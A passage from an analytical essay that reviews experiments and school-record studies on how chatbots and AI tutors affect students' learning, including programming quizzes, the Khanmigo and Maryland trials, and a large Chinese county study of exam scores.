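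The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 SD). That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper and the summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, both say 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while coding and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think taught them to diagnose errors.

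People with seven or more years of coding experience also scored lower on average with AI. This is a problem for the compromise of allowing AI once students have learned the basics, because these programmers knew the basics of Python very well but were still beginners with Trio.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
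|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

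The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the control group's 67%, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. Some people in the top half let the AI write their code and still understood it, because they asked about it afterward. They resemble the users of older tutoring software who learned from a bottom-out hint by explaining it to themselves. However, the groups are tiny, and people who ask thoughtful questions might have done well anyway.

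A programmer's critique, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the comparison was unfair because the control group had to work in an unfamiliar coding window without the autocomplete programmers normally rely on, and everyone had to hurry. This is a strong objection to any conclusion about speed but a weaker one to the quiz result, since worse tools would be more likely to lower the control group's scores than raise them. The critique also objects, more convincingly, that a quiz taken minutes later is a poor measure of learning.

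Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computing students in Sydney three introductory C programming tasks and analysed the results of 55 students. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the Google group 69%. But on ten questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. After 48 hours the scores were 39% and 52%, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations.

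The questions covered general programming ideas and details of the students' own solutions. One asked students to recall a line of the code they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. People naturally remember less of code they did not write, and neither group had to write a new program. The experiment therefore measures memory of one piece of work better than programming skill.

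The ChatGPT group did not forget faster, either. The gap between the groups was already there at the end of the session and stayed about the same size. But everyone answered the same questions both times, so the first round served as retrieval practice and probably slowed forgetting in both groups.

### Brain recordings of essay writers

Bergh and Vassar borrowed one of their questions from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of people writing essays over four months. As Bergh and Vassar summarise it, those who wrote with AI showed the lowest neural engagement, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

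These recordings are weaker evidence about learning than a test score. Scalp electrodes measure electrical activity, which changes from one task to another. Revising a chatbot's draft is a different task from composing an essay, and usually an easier one, so we would expect different brain activity even if the writer's abilities had not changed. The difficulty with quoting has the same simple explanation as the forgotten lines of code. Liu and colleagues also list the work among experiments limited by small samples.

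Bergh and Vassar's physical measurements of mental effort were inconclusive. They tracked pupil size and heart rate and found no reliable difference between the groups in how either changed from task to task, but they had to discard about two-thirds of the heart recordings. The students' own ratings showed a clearer difference, with the ChatGPT group reporting a smaller increase in effort as the tasks got harder.

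### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

The strongest result against the claim of harm comes from an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study one of three technical topics (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing tool CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All the students had a short introductory text and could search the web. About half, chosen at random, could also use an ordinary ChatGPT account that was already open on their screens. They got no instructions on how to use it, and it had no safeguards against copying. Proctors in the room watched for cheating.

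About 70% of students with access to AI used it. On an unaided multiple-choice test straight afterwards, students without access answered 56.3% of questions correctly, and access raised this by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD). Nearly all the students returned about a week later for an unannounced test, also unaided, and earlier access raised scores by 3.9 points (0.21 SD). If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so the lasting gain is likely but not certain. The students also wrote a second essay without AI, and graders rated the essays of those with earlier access 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

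One weakness of the immediate result is that students with access to AI broke the rules on the first test more often, for instance by consulting other sources. When Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller delayed gain is in some ways more trustworthy.

The researchers read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Of the students who used it, 61% only worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 SD better than the control group's, but when they wrote alone a week later, they scored 0.14 SD below the control group. On the later test, they scored 0.24 SD below the control group, while the students who had asked for explanations scored 0.24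 SD above it.

This contrast fits the practice argument well, but the group that had AI do the work contains fewer than ten students, and they chose to use it that way. The classification also depends on the method. In the paper's July 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes put 32% of users in that group and reported that 76% of the immediate gain lasted a week. In the October version, 54% of the gain lasted.

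Students who had used the AI also judged its effect more accurately. They estimated that it had raised their score on the later test by about 3 points, close to the measured effect. Students without access expected it would have raised theirs by more than 25 points.

These results count against the strictest version of the case for keeping AI out of learning. The students used an unmodified chatbot however they liked, and on average they knew more afterwards. Defenders could reply that the setting was unusually favourable. The students attended a selective college, had nothing else to do for 35 minutes, knew that a test was coming and earned lottery tickets for correct answers. A teenager with several homework assignments and free time afterwards has more reason to finish quickly.

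Contractor and Reyes also cite gains among people at work. In one experiment, senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not, which fits the view that students should learn the basics before using AI. In another, adults with less education kept some of their improvement when they later worked without AI, which fits that view less well. Bergh and Vassar describe an early experiment with novices learning Python, in which AI raised coding scores and had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* covers a 2025 experiment in which 117 people wrote essays. Those with ChatGPT wrote better essays but gained neither more nor less knowledge than those without it.

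### Two sections of an economics course

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. The University of Massachusetts Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes a semester-long comparison of two sections of an advanced course on antitrust economics. The economist Christian Rojas taught both sections, with the same lectures, assignments and exams. In one section, 29 students could use tools such as ChatGPT; they received guidance on how to use them and had to disclose when they did. The other section's 28 students could not use AI and received comparable study support without it. All students took the exams on paper, without AI or notes.

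Rojas and colleagues found no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades. The students with AI reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation, participated more in class and rated the course more highly. Rojas concludes that AI helped them learn "more efficiently and confidently", though not learn more. If the reports of study time are accurate, equal scores for less work are a benefit, at least for students who use the spare time well.

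However, the comparison is too small to rule out harm. With fewer than 30 students in each section, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 SD, so a loss as large as the one in Turkey could have gone unnoticed. The sections were also whole classes that met at different times of day, but Rojas gave AI to the afternoon section, which usually does slightly worse, so the choice of section is unlikely to have hidden a loss. The result supports allowing AI under clear rules in a course with supervised exams, but it doesn't show what happens when students use chatbots without guidance.

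### What separates the harmful results from the helpful ones

| Experiment | What people worked on | Effect of AI on the unaided test | When they took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Maths problems | −0.20 SD | Same session |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | −0.19 SD | Same session |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading comprehension | −0.42 SD | Same session |
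| Shen and Tamkin | A new programming package | −0.74 SD | Same session |
| Bergh and Vassar | Short programs in C | −0.77 SD | 48 hours later |
| Contractor and Reyes | Facts and concepts in a technical topic | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD | Same session, then a week later |
| UMass Amherst | A semester of economics | No measurable difference | Course exams |

The two largest losses come from the experiments on programmers, which had only 52 and 55 participants. Small experiments can detect only large effects, so when they find a clear effect, they tend to overestimate it. For example, Shen and Tamkin's pilot with 20 people found a loss of 1.7 SD, more than twice the loss in their main experiment. The losses of about 0.2 SD came from much larger groups and are probably more reliable.

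Whether the AI helps or harms learning seems to depend mainly on whether it carries out the step that the test will require. In Turkey, the exam problems closely matched the practice problems, which many students with GPT Base had let the chatbot solve. At Middlebury, the test measured what students knew about CRISPR or carbon capture, and a student who had ChatGPT explain the topic still had to follow the explanation and remember it. Drafting the essay was partly separate from learning the topic, so students could hand over some of the drafting and still learn.

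The patterns of use within each experiment fit this account, but people chose those patterns themselves. Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign learners to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. In four of them, steering learners away from just taking answers raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The methods included written advice on how to use the AI and a requirement to take notes. In the other two, scores did not change, even though the advice in one of them reduced copying. How people use a chatbot therefore affects what they learn, but telling them to use it well is not always enough.

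Part of the difference in recall between Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT and Google groups may come from time spent with the material, because the ChatGPT group averaged 16 minutes on the tasks and the Google group 24. Similarly, in records of Chinese students' homework, the AI users who finished fastest had the largest exam losses. At Middlebury, students with and without AI spent about the same time on the task. Those with AI moved only a minute or two of the 33 from writing to reading and searching, too little to account for much of their gain. Most of the benefit probably came from better explanations. Time can't explain Shen and Tamkin's result either, because their two groups took about equally long and the AI group still learned less.

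A third difference is between learning facts and learning a procedure. The clearest losses are in solving equations, adding fractions and writing code, which all require a learner to carry out a series of steps, and the clearest gain is in knowledge of a topic. The laboratory research gives a reason to expect this. Someone who reads a good explanation of carbon capture has something to remember, but someone who reads a finished solution has not practised choosing the steps. But the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study also did worse on quiz questions about concepts, and reading comprehension, which is neither a set of facts nor a fixed procedure, suffered in Liu and colleagues' third experiment.

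The experiments also differ in too many other ways to isolate this factor. The Middlebury students had more time than the people solving fractions, were a more academically selected group than the Turkish pupils and, unlike Shen and Tamkin's programmers, were not told to hurry. None of the experiments randomly assigned similar students to learn either facts or a procedure with the same chatbot and the same amount of time.

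## Experiments with AI designed to teach

In the Turkish maths experiment, practising with a plain chatbot lowered students' exam scores, while practising with one that gave hints neither lowered nor raised them. Researchers have since tested more elaborate AI tutors, some with very good results. The best results come from trials in which a teacher, a timetable or the software made sure that students worked with the tutor. When students had a tutor for a semester or longer and could choose when to use it, most hardly used it.

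### How an AI tutor is built

AI tutors usually run on the same language models as general-purpose chatbots. Developers turn a chatbot into a tutor by adding instructions, prepared material and sometimes a human supervisor.

The simplest addition is a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Such instructions kept the Turkish tutor from giving full solutions. Khanmigo, the tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023, also withholds answers. A student who asks it to solve 5x − 3 = 2x + 12 should get a question back, perhaps about how to get the x terms on one side.

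A hint helps only if it points towards the right answer, and a model that has to solve the problem may get it wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by supplying the solution in advance, as teachers did for the Turkish tutor, so that the model only has to explain it. They can also take the model out of part of the lesson. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor for business students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada. Its quiz mode has 435 multiple-choice questions with stored answers, hints and explanations, and the model writes nothing while a student practises. The quiz therefore marks the same answer the same way every time, though instructors had not yet reviewed the questions.

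Many tutors can also look things up in the course materials, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers divide lecture notes and textbook chapters into short passages and store them in a database. When a student asks a question, the software finds the best-matching passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its reply on them. CourseChat cites the passages so that students can read the originals. Its answers are more likely to use the course's own definitions and methods, but Shapiro and Lindemann warn that an answer can link to the correct textbook page and still misstate what the page says.

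Some developers make the tutor work through a lesson one step at a time. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, instructed theirs to ask a question aimed at any misconception in a student's answer, to ask for more detail if the answer was vague, and to move on only after a thoughtful reply. In the most cautious arrangement, a human tutor reads every message the AI drafts before the student sees it. This catches mistakes but gives up much of the saving that makes AI tutoring attractive.

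All these features affect how a tutor replies, but a student still needs a reason to write to it.

### Favourable trials at Harvard, in Nigeria and in Britain

In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues published a trial of an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course. Undergraduates took one lesson with the tutor and another in a well-designed active-learning class, the kind of teaching that had outdone a fluent lecture in the earlier Harvard experiment. Chance decided which came first. As Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, summarise the trial, students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson, judging by a test straight afterwards. They also spent less time on it, according to Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*

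The AI tutor was compared with active learning, one of the better ways to teach physics, and every student experienced both kinds of lesson, so neither a weak comparison nor differences in ability can explain this result. But Shapiro and Lindemann point out that the tutor came with structured content and built-in teaching guidance, so students were following a planned lesson and not just chatting. They could also work at their own pace, whereas a class moves at one speed. A carefully written self-paced lesson without AI might have produced some of the same gain. Harvard students are also better than most at studying alone, and the test came too early to measure retention.

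In the World Bank's trial in Edo State, Nigeria, first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools used Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4, to practise English in after-school sessions over six weeks. Potkalitsky reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English and a larger one on a combined measure that included digital skills. Copilot is a general-purpose chatbot, so most of the teaching design was in the teacher-supervised sessions rather than the software.

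The comparison students did not attend these sessions, so the 0.23 SD measures the combined effect of extra hours of English, a supervising teacher, a computer and a chatbot. Practice on a computer would probably improve digital skills whatever program the students used. To find out how much the AI contributed, researchers would need another group that spent the same number of hours after school with a teacher and a textbook. Students willing to stay late for English practice are also likely to be keener than average, so a whole class might gain less.

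The World Bank researchers suggest that a full year of such sessions could be worth one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That assumes the later weeks would help as much as the first six, which nobody has tested. Which part of the programme works matters less, however, to a ministry deciding whether to pay for it. Henkel and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in Ghana when they tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. Pupils in eleven schools used it at school twice a week and improved by about 0.36 SD, but they too got scheduled practice along with the tutor.

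The British trial had the strictest comparison. LearnLM is a language model that Google trained further for teaching, and Eedi is a website where pupils practise maths. In 2025 Google and Eedi reported a trial in five secondary schools (Oreopoulos and Low also summarise the trial). When a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception, Eedi opened a text chat with a tutor. In some sessions, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages, and in the others LearnLM drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils in the AI sessions did at least as well as those whose tutors worked without AI.

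Pupils had the same kind of help at the same moment in both conditions, so extra time cannot explain the result. Human supervision could explain part of it, because the expert could correct a bad message before any pupil read it. The pupils also thought they were chatting with a person in every session. A 12-year-old may try harder for a human tutor than for a machine and would have less reason to demand the answer. The trial is good evidence that AI can draft what a competent tutor would say, but weaker evidence about what a pupil would learn from the same model alone.

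Oreopoulos and Low notice that in these trials, the conversation with the tutor was already under way when the measurement began. The lesson consisted of using the tutor, the timetable set aside time for it, or the website opened the chat. In ordinary schoolwork, by contrast, a confused student has to decide to ask for help.

### Students who did not want the hints

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included practice software without a chatbot.

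The programme raised scores on the district's maths test by 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for students who took part for all of that second year. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3 SD but often cost several thousand dollars per student, whereas this one cost about $15 a year.

However, earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor imply about the same gain per hour of practice. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so it can't rule out a small contribution from Khanmigo, but the scores can be explained without one. The 0.14 SD that Salman Khan highlights in his blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* is also for the whole programme, so it isn't evidence for the tutor in particular.

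Students' limited use of Khanmigo may explain why it added so little. According to the message records, almost every student (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which he or she had made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

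Many students tried to make Khanmigo give them the answer and largely stopped using it when it would not, according to *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026). The extra click needed to open the chat does not seem to have been the obstacle. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote.

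Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor. A student who asks for help before trying a problem now gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, Khanmigo opens automatically to work through the problem. Khan also plans to give students credit for redoing a problem with its help. The redesign fits the laboratory evidence that an explanation is more useful after an attempt, but the Tennessee results come from the older version. The closest test of the new approach is a one-class experiment in the same district, in which Oreopoulos and colleagues randomised both access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but on a short test a week later the benefit was small and could have been due to chance.

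A trial of an AI reading tutor had the same difficulty with younger children. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a plan for children to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, some alone and some with a trained helper to motivate them. LA School Report noted that they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. The helpers increased use of the tutor, but reading scores did not rise.

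### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, Jing Liu, an education researcher there, randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses and the other 15 to teach without it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could look up course materials the professor had selected. Professors could set it to answer directly or to guide students towards the answer.

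*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports results for 2,379 undergraduates that look alarming. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the AI assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Across all the courses the loss was 0.29 SD, though this result was somewhat more likely to be due to chance. The estimated loss among students who were the first in their families to attend university was more than twice that of other students.

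Engagement with the course website fell even further. Within the same courses, students with access viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD), were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and participated much less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (−0.90 SD).

But hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, draws attention to figures inside the paper. Only about 15% of students with access used it even once, and around 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, a 15% share of users would have to produce the whole fall in the average:

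loss per user = 0.37 SD ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss of 2.5 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, and a few conversations with a chatbot are very unlikely to do that. More directly, the university's statement, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it, so conversations with it can't explain the loss.

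If the effect is real, it must have reached students in some other way. Professors may have taught differently once their course had an assistant, for example by answering fewer questions or setting fewer online tasks. Students may also have taken an official chatbot as permission to use ChatGPT, which was available to both groups. In the survey, users of the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions, but this cannot explain lower grades among the non-users.

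Chance could also explain the result, despite the random assignment. The trial has thousands of students but only 30 professors, and professors differ in how strictly they mark and how many quizzes they set. A professor who sets few online quizzes lowers the participation figure for the whole class, whether or not anyone opens the assistant. Final grades are also a poor substitute for an unaided test.

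The trial provides little evidence about tutoring because only two professors ended the term with the guiding mode switched on. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on the students' own work. Bartanen thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the negative effects because so few students used the tool. That seems right for the claim that talking to the assistant lowered grades, but the low use is a more dependable finding, and it matches the results from Tennessee.

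Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put the wider release on hold. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a smaller randomized trial of a similar assistant in an introductory marketing course, found no significant effect on grades, interest or confidence. Students who used that assistant more did no better than those who used it less.

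### Advice by email in Chile

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two experiments in the same econometrics course at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile. The course is compulsory and hard, and students must pass it to enter the master's stage of their degree. Gallegos built an assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of the course's notes, problem sets, exams and solutions, and every student could open it through a link.

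Before the 2025 midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages encouraging them to try the assistant. The messages raised the share who had used it by 11 percentage points but did not improve midterm scores. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again, and about half received three emails on how to study with the assistant. The emails advised students to have it act as a tutor and reason step by step, gave prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told students to check its answers. These students scored 0.21 SD higher on the final exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. Their scores improved on questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions.

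The midterm result is weaker evidence against the assistant than it looks, because encouragement led only about one extra student in nine to try it. Even if each of those extra students had gained 0.5 SD, the average for the whole group would have risen by only about 0.05 SD, far too little to detect among 303 students.

The more encouraging result, a gain of 0.21 SD, is also hard to attribute entirely to tutor-style use. The emails increased self-reported use of this kind by 10 percentage points. If those students accounted for the whole effect, each would have gained about 2 SD, which is as implausible as the corresponding figure for Maryland. The advice probably helped in ways that the one survey question did not capture. A student may benefit from generating practice questions without describing the assistant as a tutor, and could follow the same advice with ordinary ChatGPT or a friend.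 With 289 students in the analysis, chance may also have inflated the estimate.

Both groups in the second experiment could use the assistant throughout, so the experiment compares advice with no advice and cannot show whether the course was better with AI than without it. It does show that advice sent in three emails can help. Students could still ask the assistant for answers, but they faced a difficult exam that they would have to take without a chatbot.

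### What sustained learning over seven weeks

Most of these trials tested students soon after they had used the AI, but Akgun and Toker waited seven weeks. Their 89 participants were taking an applied statistics course at an American public university. Before the lessons on multiple regression (a method for predicting one quantity from several others), each student attempted questions from the step-by-step AI tutor, which withheld the solutions. This is called pretesting, and it is closely related to productive failure. All the students then received the same instruction and took a first test.

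The researchers randomly divided them into three groups only after that. Each group had three more AI sessions over the seven weeks. Two raters read the conversations and scored each student's effort from 0 to 1.

| Practice with the AI over seven weeks | Effort | Final test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| It asked questions, adapted them to earlier answers and gave feedback | 0.85 | 78 |
| It asked a fixed series of questions and gave no feedback | 0.74 | 75 |
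| Students asked it whatever they liked | 0.49 | 67 |

Students whose questions adapted to their answers scored 0.92 SD higher at the end than those who directed their own sessions. Total conversation length was similar in the three groups, so the advantage does not seem to come from more time with the AI. The result fits Roediger and Karpicke's findings on retrieval practice.

The adaptive questions had no clear advantage over the fixed ones, which a teacher could have printed on paper. Scores with the fixed questions were 7 points higher than with free conversation, though that gap was less certain. So the experiment supports retrieval practice more than it supports AI. The chatbot may have helped mainly by delivering the questions on schedule.

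The experiment cannot answer the question in the paper's title, whether gains from AI pretesting persist, because every student had the pretesting. The test was also a rough measure, since it had only 14 questions and students' first scores did not predict their final ones. The researchers excluded students who had incomplete data or had not followed the procedures, which left 27 and 28 people in the two question-answering groups and 34 in the free-conversation group. If less willing students were more likely to drop out of the more demanding sessions, the groups in those sessions would look better than they should.

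### AI for tutors and teachers

When AI assists the teacher, students can't use it to avoid the work, but the teacher can. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might say next during an online session. In a 2025 trial by Wang and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low summarise, these suggestions raised students' mastery of topics by 4 percentage points, and the least experienced tutors benefited most. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a trial with 354 students in which teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard AI-drafted comments on essays. Students revised their essays better after these comments than after purely human ones, though this does not show that they could write a better essay alone. Results were worse in a chain of private schools in Turkey, where Sungu and colleagues randomly gave some of 193 teachers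 an AI assistant fitted to the national curriculum. The teachers used it mostly to produce notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, their students found lessons less enjoyable, interesting and important than other students did, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among students of teachers whose classes had already been doing poorly. Sungu suspects that weaker teachers used the material unedited, while stronger ones treated it as a first draft. However, he did not observe the lessons, and teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools. Tutor CoPilot may have worked better because a tutor in the middle of a session still has to listen to the student and choose a reply, whereas a teacher can have AI write a whole worksheet.

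### Does good design answer the practice argument?

The favourable trials show that AI need not do the student's work, contrary to the practice argument's second premise. At Harvard, students learned more with an AI tutor than in a good class, and British pupils did at least as well with AI-drafted messages as with a human tutor's. No trial has yet shown that students taught by an AI tutor do better on an unaided test weeks later than students given an equally good lesson without AI. Even so, the strictest version of the case is hard to defend, because it requires that nobody can learn a skill with AI's help.

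The trials differ in many ways, but the results broadly follow what brought students to the tutor.

| Trial | What brought students to the AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | It was the lesson | About twice the gain of an active class |
| Nigeria | After-school sessions with a teacher | +0.23 SD in English |
| LearnLM and Eedi | The website opened a chat after a telling mistake | At least as good as human tutors alone |
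| Oreopoulos and Low | Their own choice, during supervised practice | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, much as without AI |
| Maryland | Their own choice | Little use; lower grades, for unclear reasons |
| Gallegos, before the midterm | Their own choice, after encouragement | No measurable effect |
| Gallegos, before the final | Their own choice, with advice on how to study | +0.21 SD |

Critics of AI in education can find support in the lower half of the table. They expect students to prefer getting the answer to working for it, and in Tennessee many students did. Software that withholds answers cannot change that preference, and what students do when they don't get an answer depends on where they are.

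In Tennessee, students worked in a classroom with a teacher and a set of exercises. Those who ignored Khanmigo still had to do the problems, so they got practice anyway, and scores rose slightly. At home, a student who dislikes the tutor's questions can paste the problem into a general-purpose chatbot and get the solution in seconds, which defeats the tutor's restrictions however well its developers chose them. Developers of older tutoring software also faced the assistance dilemma, but their students had no other program that would do any assignment for free. If a company loosened its tutor's rules to keep students from leaving, it would bring back the copying that the rules were meant to prevent.

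Good design therefore answers the practice argument fairly well for supervised lessons, but poorly for homework. The Chilean experiment is the main reason for hope about unsupervised study, but its students were adults with a demanding exam a few weeks away. Younger pupils with a worksheet due the next day may not respond to advice the same way.

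## School records of students who use AI on their own

In experiments, researchers give students a chatbot for an hour or a semester. School records cover students who started using one on their own and continued for months or years, mostly at home, where an AI tutor's restrictions are easiest to avoid. Because nobody assigned these students to use AI or go without it, researchers need a comparison that can substitute for random assignment. Most of the dispute over their results concerns whether that comparison is fair.

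### Thirty months of exams in a Chinese county

The largest such study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in a county of more than a million people in central China. Its data include marks from monthly closed-book exams in every subject and from the provincial exams that decide entry to high school and college. Most of the students also did weekly homework on an online platform, which recorded their marks and the time between opening an assignment and handing it in. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. The share using it had risen from almost zero in 2022 to about 80%. They mainly used general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

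The researchers estimated the effect of AI using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in users' results with the change in non-users' results over the same period.

1. Take the students who first used AI in a particular month, such as September 2024.
2. Find how much their average exam score changed between the month before and a later month, such as March 2025.
3. Find how much the average changed between the same two months among students who never used AI.
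4. Subtract the non-users' change from the users' change.

Strömberg and colleagues repeated this for every starting month and averaged the results. The time users spent on an assignment, for example, fell from 64 minutes to 45, while non-users went on taking 64:

effect = (45 − 64) − (64 − 64) = −19 minutes

If the March exam was unusually hard, both groups' scores would fall, and the subtraction would remove that drop. The method also allows for users who were stronger or weaker than non-users to begin with. The result would be wrong if something else changed for the users alone at about the time they started using AI, so the researchers have to assume that, without AI, the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel. The scores did move in parallel before the users started, and at almost the same level.

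| Outcome | Effect of starting to use AI | When the effect reached its full size |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | After about six months |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes | After about six months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | After about six months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | After about two years |
| College entrance exam | −18% | After about two years |

The effect may have taken longer to appear on the entrance exams because they cover several years of material, including lessons from before a student started using AI. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% on the monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

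Lower secondary students lost 24% and upper secondary students 17%. This gives some support to keeping AI from beginners, although teachers told the researchers that the older students also had more supervised work. However, the top third of students lost 24% and the bottom third 16%, which counts against the idea that a good grounding protects students. These are percentages of the overall average, so part of this gap may arise because stronger students have more marks to lose.

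The losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%), followed by science and maths (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). But in the chatbot experiments, the clearest losses were in procedures such as solving equations. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because marks vary more in the social sciences than in maths. The losses are about 0.9 standard deviations in the social sciences and 0.84 in maths.

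### Fast homework and low exam marks

The homework records suggest why exam scores fell. Students who did not use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, and those who spent longer got better marks in both homework and exams. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes and 50% in under 45. These fast workers got very low exam marks but very high homework marks, about as high as chatbots get on similar questions. Strömberg and colleagues interpret this as students outsourcing their homework to AI.

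AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. They had been no stronger than the non-users beforehand but got higher homework marks, so they probably did use AI for homework. The result suggests that AI does little harm to students who keep up their own work, but there is no sign that it helped them in the exams.

The researchers warn against concluding that spending more time on homework would reverse the harm. Students chose how long to work, and those who worked longer may have had watchful parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot. If so, other students might simply spend the time copying if their school required an hour of homework.

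The time saved is also too small to explain the loss alone. Students in the county spend 42 to 44 hours a week on lessons and homework, and AI saved them 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or about 5 to 6%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study because students practise recalling and using material. They also suspect that students who outsource their weekend assignments also outsource other work and learn less in class. Both explanations are plausible, and the first fits laboratory research on retrieval practice, but the records do not cover weekday homework or attention in lessons.

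### How large is a fall of 20%?

The researchers put scores on a scale where 100 is the average for students who had not started using AI. Scores averaged across all subjects had a standard deviation of 14.7 points on this scale, so the fall in monthly exam scores comes to

20 ÷ 14.7 ≈ 1.4 SD

That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, manager of the bank's Human Capital Project, calls this "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research.

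The fall is large in SD terms partly because marks were averaged across subjects. A student may be good at maths and poor at English, so averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between students than marks in any one subject. In maths alone, the SD was 26.2 points and the fall was 22 points, or 0.84 SD, which would take the middle student to about the 20th percentile. Most experiments test one subject, so 0.84 SD is the fairer figure to compare with their results.

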